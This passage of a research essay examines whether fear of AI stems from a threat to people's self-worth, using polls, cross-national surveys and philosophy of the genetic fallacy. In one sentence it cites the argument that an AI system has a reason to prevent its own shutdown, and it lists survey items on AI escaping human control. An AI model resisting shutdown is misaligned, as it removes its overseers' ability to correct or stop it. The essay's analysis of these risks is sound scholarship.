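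The two groups may have different reasons to worry. A graduate who writes reports may worry because chatbots can write them too, while a truck driver may have nothing to fear from chatbots but expect self-driving trucks. If so, a poll's result could depend on whether its wording made people think of software or of machines in general. In Gallup's polls of workers, the share of graduates who worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* reports.

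That rise coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, so graduates became more worried when machines began to do intellectual work. The self-worth version predicts this, but anyone paid for intellectual work also had a financial reason to worry. Retired graduates would be a better test because they have no job to lose. If they worried more than retired people without degrees who knew as much about AI, the financial explanation would look weaker.

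Extinction is the worry that the self-worth version most needs to explain. ABC News compares the parties on it, and Quinnipiac's 73% covers all adults, so neither figure shows whether graduates fear extinction more than other people do. Even if a poll found that they did, politics could be the reason, because American graduates lean Democratic and Democrats are now more worried about extinction. In 2021, when Republicans were more concerned about AI, the same lean would have made graduates appear less worried.

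### Is it a fear of privileged men?

There are too few affluent white men to account for most of the fear for human survival that Quinnipiac found, though Kate Crawford's remark about them suggests they might.

White men are too small a share of adults to account for most of the concern about AI threatening human survival. CBS News (2026) reports that its May sample, adjusted to match the adult population, was 48% men and 63% white, so about 30% were white men. Even if every white man in the country was concerned, about 61% of other adults would also have to be concerned to reach the 73% that Quinnipiac found. By the same reasoning, at least 48% of women were concerned, even if every man was.

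For the 38% who were *very* concerned, this calculation shows only that at least 11% of the people who aren't white men felt that way. White men could still be overrepresented among the most frightened, but the political results don't suggest that they are. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, and a smaller share of Democrats are men. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters for an advocacy group, found that 36% of the Democrats and 53% of the Republicans in its sample were men. This is only weak evidence, because the worried Democrats could be mostly men.

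Other worries also extend beyond the privileged. In the October poll, majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that in 11 of 37 countries, most of them rich, women were more likely than men to expect AI to reduce jobs.

Crawford may have been right that the loudest voices, the people who write books and testify to senators about superintelligence, are mostly affluent white men, but most people who share their worry are not.

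### People who use AI

People who use AI often seem to worry about it less. In April 2026, Chapman University in California surveyed 1,221 adults about their fears. The Greek sports and news site Gazzetta.gr reported in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

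In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio says he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity with AI breeds trust or whether technology enthusiasts are optimists anyway. Quinnipiac's polls suggest that familiarity does little to build trust. In the year to March 2026, the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. Some people probably started using AI because an employer or teacher wanted them to, and using it did not reduce their dislike.

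Santoro and Monin left open whether people who use AI tools every day still feel that machines threaten what makes humans special. Regular users have seen these tools do clever things and make mistakes, so they might feel more threatened than other people or less. Chapman's figures bear on this question but can't answer it, because someone could feel outclassed by a chatbot without thinking that it will harm elections.

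### What people say they fear

The October poll for ABC News gives the most useful ranking, because the same people rated each risk. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for growing inequality, and 33% for extinction, which ranked last.

Pew's figure on jobs is slightly higher, with 71% expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs, but this is a prediction and not strictly a worry. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of workers worried that AI could make their own job obsolete. Gallup's latest figure for the same worry about technology in general is 27%.

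Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS found the same order that month, although most people worried about both. Many also distrust AI companies. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies, and another 29% did not have much. In May, CBS found that large majorities thought companies were encouraging AI use to gain power and to replace workers.

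These answers don't fit a fear of being surpassed very well. Someone with that fear should object to a machine smarter than they are, whoever owns it. Much of the public seems to have the more ordinary fear that powerful people will use AI against them. They may be wrong about the companies' intentions, but they distinguish those intentions from the machine's intelligence.

Chapman's survey found a similar pattern. AI harming the political process ranked third among Americans' fears, at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships ranked lower, though still in the top 25. According to Gazzetta.gr, this was the first time the researchers had asked specifically about AI, so the results can't support Marketplace's description of AI as climbing the list.

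In interviews, people mix these worries together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was jobs, including his own, because he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Then he brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots kill people. Another person said they had "all the normal concerns" and mentioned a lack of personal connections and people becoming lazy.

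### How much of this could be about identity

The share of Americans whose fear of AI is tied to intelligence depends on how broadly that fear is defined. None of the five risks in the October poll concerns the pain of being less intelligent than a machine. If the definition also includes the loss of human abilities, the share could be as high as the 62% who saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI.

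The higher figure is a large overestimate. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way and regret it, but hardly any feel inferior to the device. People who worry about losing the ability to decide are worried about dependence, which would be even worse if the AI were stupid. The same goes for worries about relationships, since a parent who fears that her son will prefer a chatbot to his friends isn't worried about her own rank.

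Concerns about creativity come closer to the question of identity. Adults under 30 are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that chatbots help it, according to McClain and Park. Some of them may feel that their own ideas seem weak compared with a chatbot's. Others may just have noticed that they've stopped trying to come up with ideas.

The format of a question also changes the share, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. The percentages for the five risks in the October poll add up to 287%, so the average person called almost three of them high. For many of the 62%, losing the ability to decide may have been a minor worry, and a question that allowed only one answer would almost certainly produce a much lower figure.

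Pollsters could also be missing the feeling because people can't choose a worry that isn't on the list. To find out how much this matters, pollsters could ask a random half of the sample to describe their greatest worry in their own words, and the other half to choose from a list that includes "my own abilities will seem worthless". If many people chose that answer but almost nobody wrote it unprompted, some of those writing their own answers would be hiding the feeling or failing to think of it, and some of those using the list would be agreeing with a suggestion.

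Polls currently show that people worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In October, 57% of people called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. Reluctance to admit weakness may explain some of the gap, and pollsters find the same pattern with crime and the economy. But if fear of AI came from a threat to people's own self-worth, we would expect more people to call it bad for themselves than for society.

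The March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) came closest to asking people directly how they would treat a superior machine. If AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% would rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on only the human, and 3% on only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks the wish for a human second opinion reflects a lack of trust in AI. Still, more than four-fifths of respondents were willing to take advice from an AI that was more accurate than a doctor.

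## What predicts worry across countries and individuals

Americans are more afraid of AI than people in most other countries surveyed, so some of their worry may have causes specific to the United States. International surveys can show how much fear depends on where people live, while studies of individuals can show who worries most within a country and whether those people prize intelligence more than others do.

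### Fear of AI in six jobs

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated how much a good human in each job should have eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much AI could have the same traits at its full potential. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

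Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, while AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. To check that the differences between countries weren't just due to chance, the researchers created 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from the whole pool. The real countries differed from one another far more than the imaginary ones did.

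The researchers expected people to fear AI in a job when they thought it lacked the traits the job needs. For each participant and job, they counted how many of the eight traits the participant thought AI could supply at the required level. If a participant thought a judge should score 90 for fairness and AI could reach only 70, fairness counted as missing. Fear fell by about one point for each trait that participants thought AI could supply.

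That count explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear between individual answers, but 40% of the variation between the averages for each job in each country. Averaging 500 answers cancels out most individual differences, which makes a weak tendency much easier to see. So the count might help a government predict how Italians in general will react to AI judges, but it is almost useless for predicting one person's reaction. Some of the 40% reflects differences between jobs, since the figure fell to 15% when the researchers accounted for AI being feared more in some jobs than in others.

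On average, people were less afraid of AI when they thought it had the traits of a good doctor or judge. They should have been more afraid if they feared AI because it was becoming too much like them. On their own, people's ratings of AI's potential had no detectable relation to fear. But among people with the same requirements and the same number of missing traits, those who thought AI had more potential were slightly more afraid, as this explanation predicts. The three measures overlap, so it is hard to know what that result means. The study also isn't a direct test of the self-worth version, because intelligence was only one of the eight traits in the count.

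Dong and colleagues also asked participants how afraid they thought other people in their country were. Most guessed too high, and people who were more afraid themselves gave higher guesses. Critics who explain why other people fear AI may also overestimate that fear.

### Lower worry in parts of Asia

Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 47% of North Americans were worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. They suggest that countries differ in how their stories depict AI, in their past experience with intelligent machines and in government policy. They also cite a study in which Chinese participants cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it.

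News coverage may contribute. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often portrayed the program as unthreatening. Go was invented in China, so a machine's mastery of it could easily have hurt people's pride there. The calmer coverage suggests that the same intellectual defeat can seem threatening or harmless depending on who describes it, though the articles don't show what readers felt.

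In another study that Brauner and colleagues review, Chinese participants who followed the media more saw more advantages in AI, but media use was unrelated to their other views of it. State influence over the media might explain this. It might also make some people reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, in which case surveys would understate their worry.

In the 20-country study, national wealth, religiosity, the rule of law, individualism and progress in AI did not correlate significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.44 or stronger to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one.

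"Asia" is also too broad a category, since India had some of the highest fear of all. In October 2023, Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for the British government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that in Singapore, South Korea and Italy, more people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite. More people thought the risks were greater in the United States, Canada, three other countries and Japan, even though Japan looked relaxed in another survey.

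India's results seem to conflict too. Brauner and colleagues describe an eight-country survey in which people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited about AI and people in richer countries were more worried. But an Indian who is excited about AI in general might still dread meeting an AI judge. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, for example by avoiding the extremes, which could explain part of an 11-point difference between two countries. This affects the order in which each country ranks the six jobs less, because the ranking only compares answers from the same country.

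These surveys didn't measure how much people in each country prize intelligence. Even if worry were higher in countries that prize it more, the worried people in those countries might not be the ones who prize it.

### What makes AI seem threatening

In a 1963 survey of Americans, published in 1970, Robert Lee distinguished between seeing the computer as a useful tool and seeing it as an awesome thinking machine. The second view matters most for the self-worth version, and a scale that combined the two could not have measured it separately.

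Modern scales also cover several things at once. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* describes an earlier American measure by Liang and Lee with four questions. One is about robots that make their own decisions and another is about robots replacing workers, so a person could score high because of either. About a quarter of Americans scored high for fear on this measure. Dong and colleagues report that people with less education and lower incomes were more afraid, the opposite of the fourth prediction, though they may have been more worried about their jobs.

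The four kinds of anxiety on Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale can have different consequences. Brauner and colleagues describe a Turkish study in which people who were anxious about learning to use AI or about humanlike AI had more negative attitudes toward AI in general. Anxiety about learning could come from a fear of looking stupid, but also from bad software or too little time.

According to the theory behind the Threats of AI scale, people become afraid when they think a threat is serious and see no good way to cope with it. They may then avoid the subject or reject the warning. If the theory is right, someone who insists that no machine can think might be doing so out of fear, as Turing suspected. However, tests haven't clearly confirmed the theory.

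In autumn 2019, before chatbots became popular, the scale's developers randomly assigned each of their 891 German participants to consider one of three uses of AI. Participants rated three statements about each of four things that AI might do, from 1 for "non-threatening" to 5 for "very threatening". The average ratings were as follows:

| What the AI does | Lending | Recruitment | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
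| Recognises something, such as a disease | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts how it will develop | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends an action | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides on an action | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Participants found an AI that decides on a treatment far more threatening than one that recommends the same treatment, although it doesn't need to be much cleverer. This is presumably because no doctor could overrule it. They were hardly bothered by an AI that detects diseases, even though doctors train for years to do that. These results suggest that people object more to losing control than to being outperformed. Radiologists might have answered differently, since the AI would be matching their own skill.

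People who found AI more threatening also reported more fear. The researchers call the effect small, at 0.186 points of fear for each extra point of perceived threat. But they estimated it separately for each of the four things AI might do, so a person who scored one point higher on all four would be expected to report about three-quarters of a point more fear. They measured both in the same questionnaire, so fear could also have made AI seem more threatening.

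Brauner and colleagues asked about a much wider range of possibilities. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population, each of whom rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The average ratings for some of the statements are below:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Overall value |
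|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −50.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 |
| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | 51.0 | −37.1 |
| independently writes news | 55.5 | 50.3 | −23.2 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 17.6 | 49.0 | −22.3 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 |
| learns faster than humans | 60.5 | 34.6 | −3.6 |
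| is humorous | −18.0 | −22.5 | 9.6 |

Few surveys include a direct question about a machine more intelligent than humans. The German respondents rated one as riskier than the average item on the list, which had a risk score of 34.7, and viewed it negatively overall. This gives the self-worth version some support. But they also thought such a machine would be slightly useful, and they disliked the idea of being watched or losing control much more than the idea of the machine. Asked what should come first in governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, more than three times the share that chose any other option.

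The ratings are also mixed evidence for distinctiveness threat. People considered a conscious AI risky, as the theory predicts. But they considered a humorous AI the least risky of all 71 possibilities, and they liked the idea overall. A sense of humour is one of the qualities that Santoro and Monin's participants considered more essential to being human after reading about AI, so the theory implies that people should have disliked the idea of a humorous AI.

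Small differences between these numbers probably mean little. Participants rated AI that writes the news as riskier than AI that destroys humanity, perhaps because they answered quickly, or because they were asked about risk to themselves and expected to see AI-written news sooner.

### Who worries more

Older Germans in the survey saw more risk in AI than younger ones, but age explained only about 4% of the differences in perceived risk (correlation 0.197). In the United States, by contrast, adults under 30 have become almost as concerned as the oldest adults. Germans who were more at ease with new technology saw slightly less risk (correlation −0.152). Age, gender, attitude to technology and readiness to use AI together explained only 5.9% of the differences in the German survey.

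Personality explained little. Openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, is the German survey's closest measure of enjoying intellectual work. People who scored higher on it expected more of the 71 possibilities to come true (0.136), but they did not see AI as riskier. If intellectual people felt especially threatened by AI, they should have seen more risk. But openness is only a rough substitute for basing one's self-worth on intelligence.

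The researchers also measured how much participants trusted other people, but left this out of their final model because it didn't help predict participants' views. Trust in the technology may matter more. Brauner and colleagues summarise a review of many earlier studies, which found that trust and familiarity reduce the perceived risk of AI designed for specific tasks, while privacy concerns increase it.

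One personality study is weak evidence against the projection version, in which ruthless people fear AI because they attribute their own ruthlessness to it. Brauner and colleagues report that the study linked people's intention to use ChatGPT to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. If projection explained their fear, one would expect such people to avoid AI. The evidence is weak because a manipulative person could find a chatbot useful and still fear a superintelligence.

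An American survey found even fewer useful predictors. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. describes how the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in October 2025 to read descriptions of 16 concerns and rate each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, ahead of job losses and autonomous weapons. The possibility of AI systems suffering ranked last by a wide margin.

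The survey compared people by age, gender, education, income, class, politics, religiosity, spirituality, knowledge of AI and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Only being a woman (β = 0.25) and being spiritual (β = 0.12) had effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to mention. Together, the characteristics explained 8% of the differences in overall concern. Education had no notable effect, contrary to the fourth prediction.

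The result for spirituality doesn't match Poulos's experience of religious faith. Spiritual people were slightly more concerned about AI, particularly about autonomous weapons (r = 0.25). They should have been less concerned if having another source of worth protected people from fear of AI. The result doesn't refute the third prediction, which is about reminding people of another source of worth just before they read about AI. Spiritual people may also be more upset by the thought of machines that kill.

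Politics didn't predict overall concern about AI, so Travis M. considers AI a non-partisan issue. But conservatives were less concerned about inequality caused by AI (r = −0.22), and Democrats and Republicans also differed most on this risk in the October 2026 poll for ABC News. Averaging sixteen concerns can hide a political difference over one or two of them.

The studies provide little evidence on whether people worry more when AI poses a greater threat to their work. The closest is *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), in which about 45% of students surveyed worried that AI would harm their career plans. The share was roughly the same for nearly every type of career they had in mind, from technology to education. But students may not know how exposed their future jobs are to AI, and some of the groups had only 30 or 40 people.

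None of these surveys measured people's intelligence, how much they enjoy thinking or how far their self-worth depends on being clever, so they can't rule out the self-worth version. It could still explain a good part of the differences between individuals, more than 90% of which remain unexplained. Some of that remainder is probably chance and careless answering, and some may be a general like or dislike of AI. In the German survey, people who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit (r = −0.639), a much stronger correlation than any with age or personality.

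### Different kinds of knowledge

The effect of knowledge seems to depend on what people know and what they are worried about. In the German study, people who scored higher on "AI readiness", a measure of how well they felt they understood AI and could use it, saw slightly less risk (r = −0.175). In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned, but the survey included only ten self-described experts, too few to show whether experts differ from everyone else. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, by contrast, those who knew more AI safety concepts were more concerned about catastrophe.

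These findings are compatible. Someone who uses AI every day may stop finding it strange and worry less about an AI that sorts job applications. The same person could become more worried about extinction after reading an argument about instrumental goals. A survey that measured only her general knowledge of AI and her overall concern might find no change.

The Harvard survey fits this pattern. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority (p = 0.005). They were also more likely to expect AI to surpass humans in almost all regards within 30 years. The classes may have persuaded them, or students who already expected powerful AI may have been keener to take one.

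Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people the same questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented arguments for AI risk in a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour.

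About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both questionnaires. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

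How much a person prizes intelligence is unlikely to change in an hour, so the rise suggests that arguments can affect risk judgements directly. But the talk might have frightened proud people more than others, and the questionnaires didn't measure pride. The study also had no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Since Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, someone with no stake in the result should repeat the experiment.

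### Harvard students and American voters

Harvard undergraduates are a promising group for testing the fourth prediction, because they were admitted largely for academic achievement and many have probably been told since childhood that they are clever. If such people fear AI more than others do, these students should be especially likely to treat extinction from AI as a priority.

About 40% of the 273 students in the Harvard survey agreed with a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*).

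At first sight this is the opposite of what the fourth prediction says, by a margin of 30 percentage points. But other surveys of the public found less agreement than the advocacy group did. Jamie E and David_Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated from answers by 2,407 people that 59% of American adults agreed. These are the results of surveys that used the statement or a very similar one:

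| Who answered | When | Share who agreed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | June 2023 | 59% | Jamie E and David_Moss |
| American voters | July 2023 | 70% | AI Policy Institute |
| Adults in nine countries, including the United States | October 2023 | 40% to 56% | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | About 40% | Hirabayashi and colleagues |
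| Audience at the Harvard talk, beforehand | March 2026 | 93% | Kestin and Soares |

Agreement in the United States was at most 56% in the nine-country survey, so the gap between Harvard students and other Americans could be 16 points or less. The share who agree also depends on how many people choose a neutral answer or say they don't know. No more than 13% of people disagreed in any of the nine countries, so at least 31% in each must have neither agreed nor disagreed.

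Age may explain some of the gap too. Jamie E and David_Moss found that Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, though a majority of them still supported it. Harvard students might therefore agree less than the average voter because of their age rather than their intelligence. The students also answered nine months after the voters did, when the statement was no longer in the news.

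Computer science students were over-represented in the sample, and students who had taken a class on AI agreed more than others. A student group concerned with AI safety also helped run the survey, and its members may have been especially likely to reply. Both biases would make the respondents more worried than Harvard students in general, so the share of all students there who agreed may well have been below 40%. That would strengthen the evidence against the fourth prediction, but comparing Harvard students with other Americans of the same age would give much better evidence.

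The people who came to the Harvard talk agreed far more than the students did, but they had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The 25 attendees from universities did not differ significantly from the other 64 in how likely they thought extinction or disempowerment was, or how much priority they gave it. This also counts slightly against the fourth prediction, although 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

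Jamie E and David_Moss also found a large gap between risk judgement and worry. They estimated that half of American adults would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% or more, yet 68% would say they worried about AI's negative effects only a little in their daily lives, or not at all. Many people therefore seem to be like Marta, the calm actuary. But some of them may not have meant their percentages seriously. When the researchers had earlier offered verbal answers instead, they estimated that 66% of adults would call extinction from AI "not at all likely".

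The people who worry more about AI can also differ from those who judge it riskier. Women were more concerned about AI overall in the Clearer Thinking survey, but at Harvard men were somewhat more likely than women to agree with the statement on extinction (p = 0.053). The men also expected AI to surpass humans sooner. A theory that explains why women worry more about AI in general may therefore not help explain who expects it to be deadly.

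When the Harvard researchers asked students to describe their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 of the 134 answers were about job losses, 17 were about relying on AI too much, and nine were about extinction. One student who worried about relying on AI too much described it as "degrading our minds" and making it harder to solve problems or be creative. Answers like this show that some students value their ability to think, but the worry is about losing that ability through disuse, which could happen even if the AI were less intelligent than the student.

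## Whether the motive behind a fear bears on its truth

If a future survey found that people whose self-worth rests on intelligence fear AI more than others who know just as much about it, that would be good evidence about why people are afraid. It would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a fear motivated by pride can still be correct.

Dismissing the belief in danger because of such a motive, without looking at the evidence, would be the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to the belief's origin). But many philosophers think a belief's origin can be a good reason to doubt it, so naming the fallacy doesn't settle whether a motive matters in a particular case.

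### Explaining a mistake before finding one

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named one form of the fallacy Bulverism, after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis complained of finding Bulverism in nearly every political argument.

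Bulver's father may have enjoyed correcting his wife, but he was still right about triangles. Turing came close to Bulverism when he attributed disbelief in thinking machines to the pride of intellectuals, though he also answered their arguments.

Lewis advised looking for an error in a belief before looking for a motive behind it. If a man believes that he has a large bank balance, someone has to check his accounts to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His wishes may explain an error in his sums, but they don't matter if the sums are right.

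This works because the accounts can be checked. Suppose instead that the man wants to borrow £500, says he has plenty in the bank to repay it, and won't show a statement. He would probably claim to have the money whether he had it or not, and a lender would be foolish to ignore that.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing where it came from. Egeland (2022) gives the example of Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, who argues that people value justice only because they are too weak to get away with injustice. Such arguments rest on the sound principle that if people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it. A thermometer stuck at 20°C provides no evidence of the room's temperature, although the room may well be at 20°C.

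In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what could make a belief reliable if not its causes. We trust a chess computer's advice because we know how its program searches for moves, even when we can't judge the move ourselves.

Other evidence can make a belief's origin irrelevant. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Boudry discusses the argument that smoking bans are suspect because the Nazis had one. He explains that it fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. Without that evidence, someone who had heard of the danger only from Nazi propaganda would have had good reason to doubt it.

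In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to separate harmless origins of belief from harmful ones. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

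Vavova points out that every belief reflects some influence that has no bearing on its truth, so such influences can't always be a reason for doubt. Her test is whether the influence gives a person good reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video, read data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to read the data that way. A convinced participant should now be less confident, because there is a 50% chance that she misread the data. To restore her confidence, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on the belief or on the arguments that led her to it. She can't just say that pet therapy does work and that she was lucky enough to see it, because that relies on the judgement in doubt.

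The experimenter might have been primed too, but she has no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before. A critic who says only that people who worry about AI might be protecting their pride gives them no more reason for doubt than the experimenter has. To put them in the participant's position, the critic would need some evidence of how many people believe in the danger for that reason.

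Wounded pride also differs from hidden images in a video because AI's actual abilities can cause it. Lee Sedol felt that his world was collapsing because AlphaGo had beaten him. If programmers feel outclassed only once AI is good at programming, their distress is evidence that it is. This doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but more capable systems can generally do more harm, so a fear that grew out of this distress would not be completely independent of the danger.

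### What a warning is worth

A made-up example can illustrate how much a motive weakens a warning as evidence. Suppose an expert warns of a danger with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A warning is then four times as likely when the danger is real, so hearing one multiplies the odds of danger by 4. Someone who thought the danger was 10% likely, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%.

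Now suppose half of experts would warn regardless of the facts, perhaps because warnings bring attention, while the other half behave as before. If the danger is real, the probability that a randomly chosen expert warns is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A warning now multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the same listener's estimate rises from 10% to about 14%.

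| Experts who would warn regardless | A warning multiplies the odds by | Risk after one warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31% |
| Half | 1.5 | 14% |
| Nine in ten | 1.07 | 11% |
| All | 1 | 10% |

The listener's estimate of the risk never falls below the 10% at which it started, because a motive can make a warning worthless without making it evidence of safety. A critic who thinks the risk is close to zero therefore needs some other reason.

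The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI experts would warn about a harmless technology, and the 10% is a convenient starting point, not an estimate of the risk from AI.

Several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. If four experts independently warn of a danger, and each warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.5, together they multiply the odds by about 5, which is more than a warning from one disinterested expert could. But if all four were persuaded on the same forum, or are paid by the same employer, the other three warnings may add very little to the first.

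### Arguments that a listener can check

The expert's motive matters in this example because the listener has only the expert's word. If the expert gives an argument the listener can check, the listener no longer has to rely on the expert's honesty or judgement. For example, the calculation showing that an AI system has a reason to prevent its own shutdown has the same result whether the person doing it is frightened, vain or well paid. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky likewise gives technical arguments priority over psychoanalysis of the people who make them.

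When a researcher puts the chance of doom at 25% without giving reasons, the estimate rests almost entirely on her word. It is therefore fair to take Cegłowski's outside view of her and consider what she stands to gain.

Most arguments about AI can be checked only in part. Anyone can check the reasoning about shutdown, but few people can judge whether designers will be able to make a system accept being switched off. Most readers have to rely on someone else's judgment about that, so that person's motives matter. Someone with something to gain can also make a valid argument but leave out inconvenient evidence. A sensible reader would look for the missing evidence or ask someone with a motive to find it.

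People who check an argument themselves don't need to worry about the speaker's motives, but their own motives can still affect their judgment. In Vavova's example, the participants had the data in front of them, but the priming had affected how they read it. A mathematician who takes pride in her intellect might find the case for AI risk overwhelming, or ridiculous, partly because of how it makes her feel. To check, she could show the argument to a colleague with less at stake, or ask herself whether she would accept the same reasoning about the risk from a dam.

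### Ng on the motives for alarm

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, lists possible motives for warning about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. Some companies that train large models want regulation that burdens their competitors, including those that release models openly. Some entrepreneurs use the danger to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings attract attention and let people play the saviour. New rules also create business for anyone who helps companies comply with them, and Ng alleges that a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian safety law, had this conflict of interest.

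Ng also describes how alarm could grow without anyone planning it. He has seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After their claims have escalated a few times, they may feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before.

None of these motives is wounded pride, so if Ng is right, the self-worth version of the claim does not explain why the people he has in mind warn about AI. They may not feel threatened by it at all. Most of the motives are also better at explaining why someone would warn the public than why they would believe the warning. A researcher who answers 10% in a long questionnaire, for example, does not attract investors or attention by doing so.

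Ng assumes in this letter that the dangers are unrealistic, so on its own the letter is an example of what Lewis complained about. But Ng is more careful than Bulver. He admits that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and says this is why he usually argues about policies and not people. He thinks arguments about substance should carry the most weight, and he declares his own commitments to the AI community and to open source.

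### Yudkowsky and Soares on the motives for building

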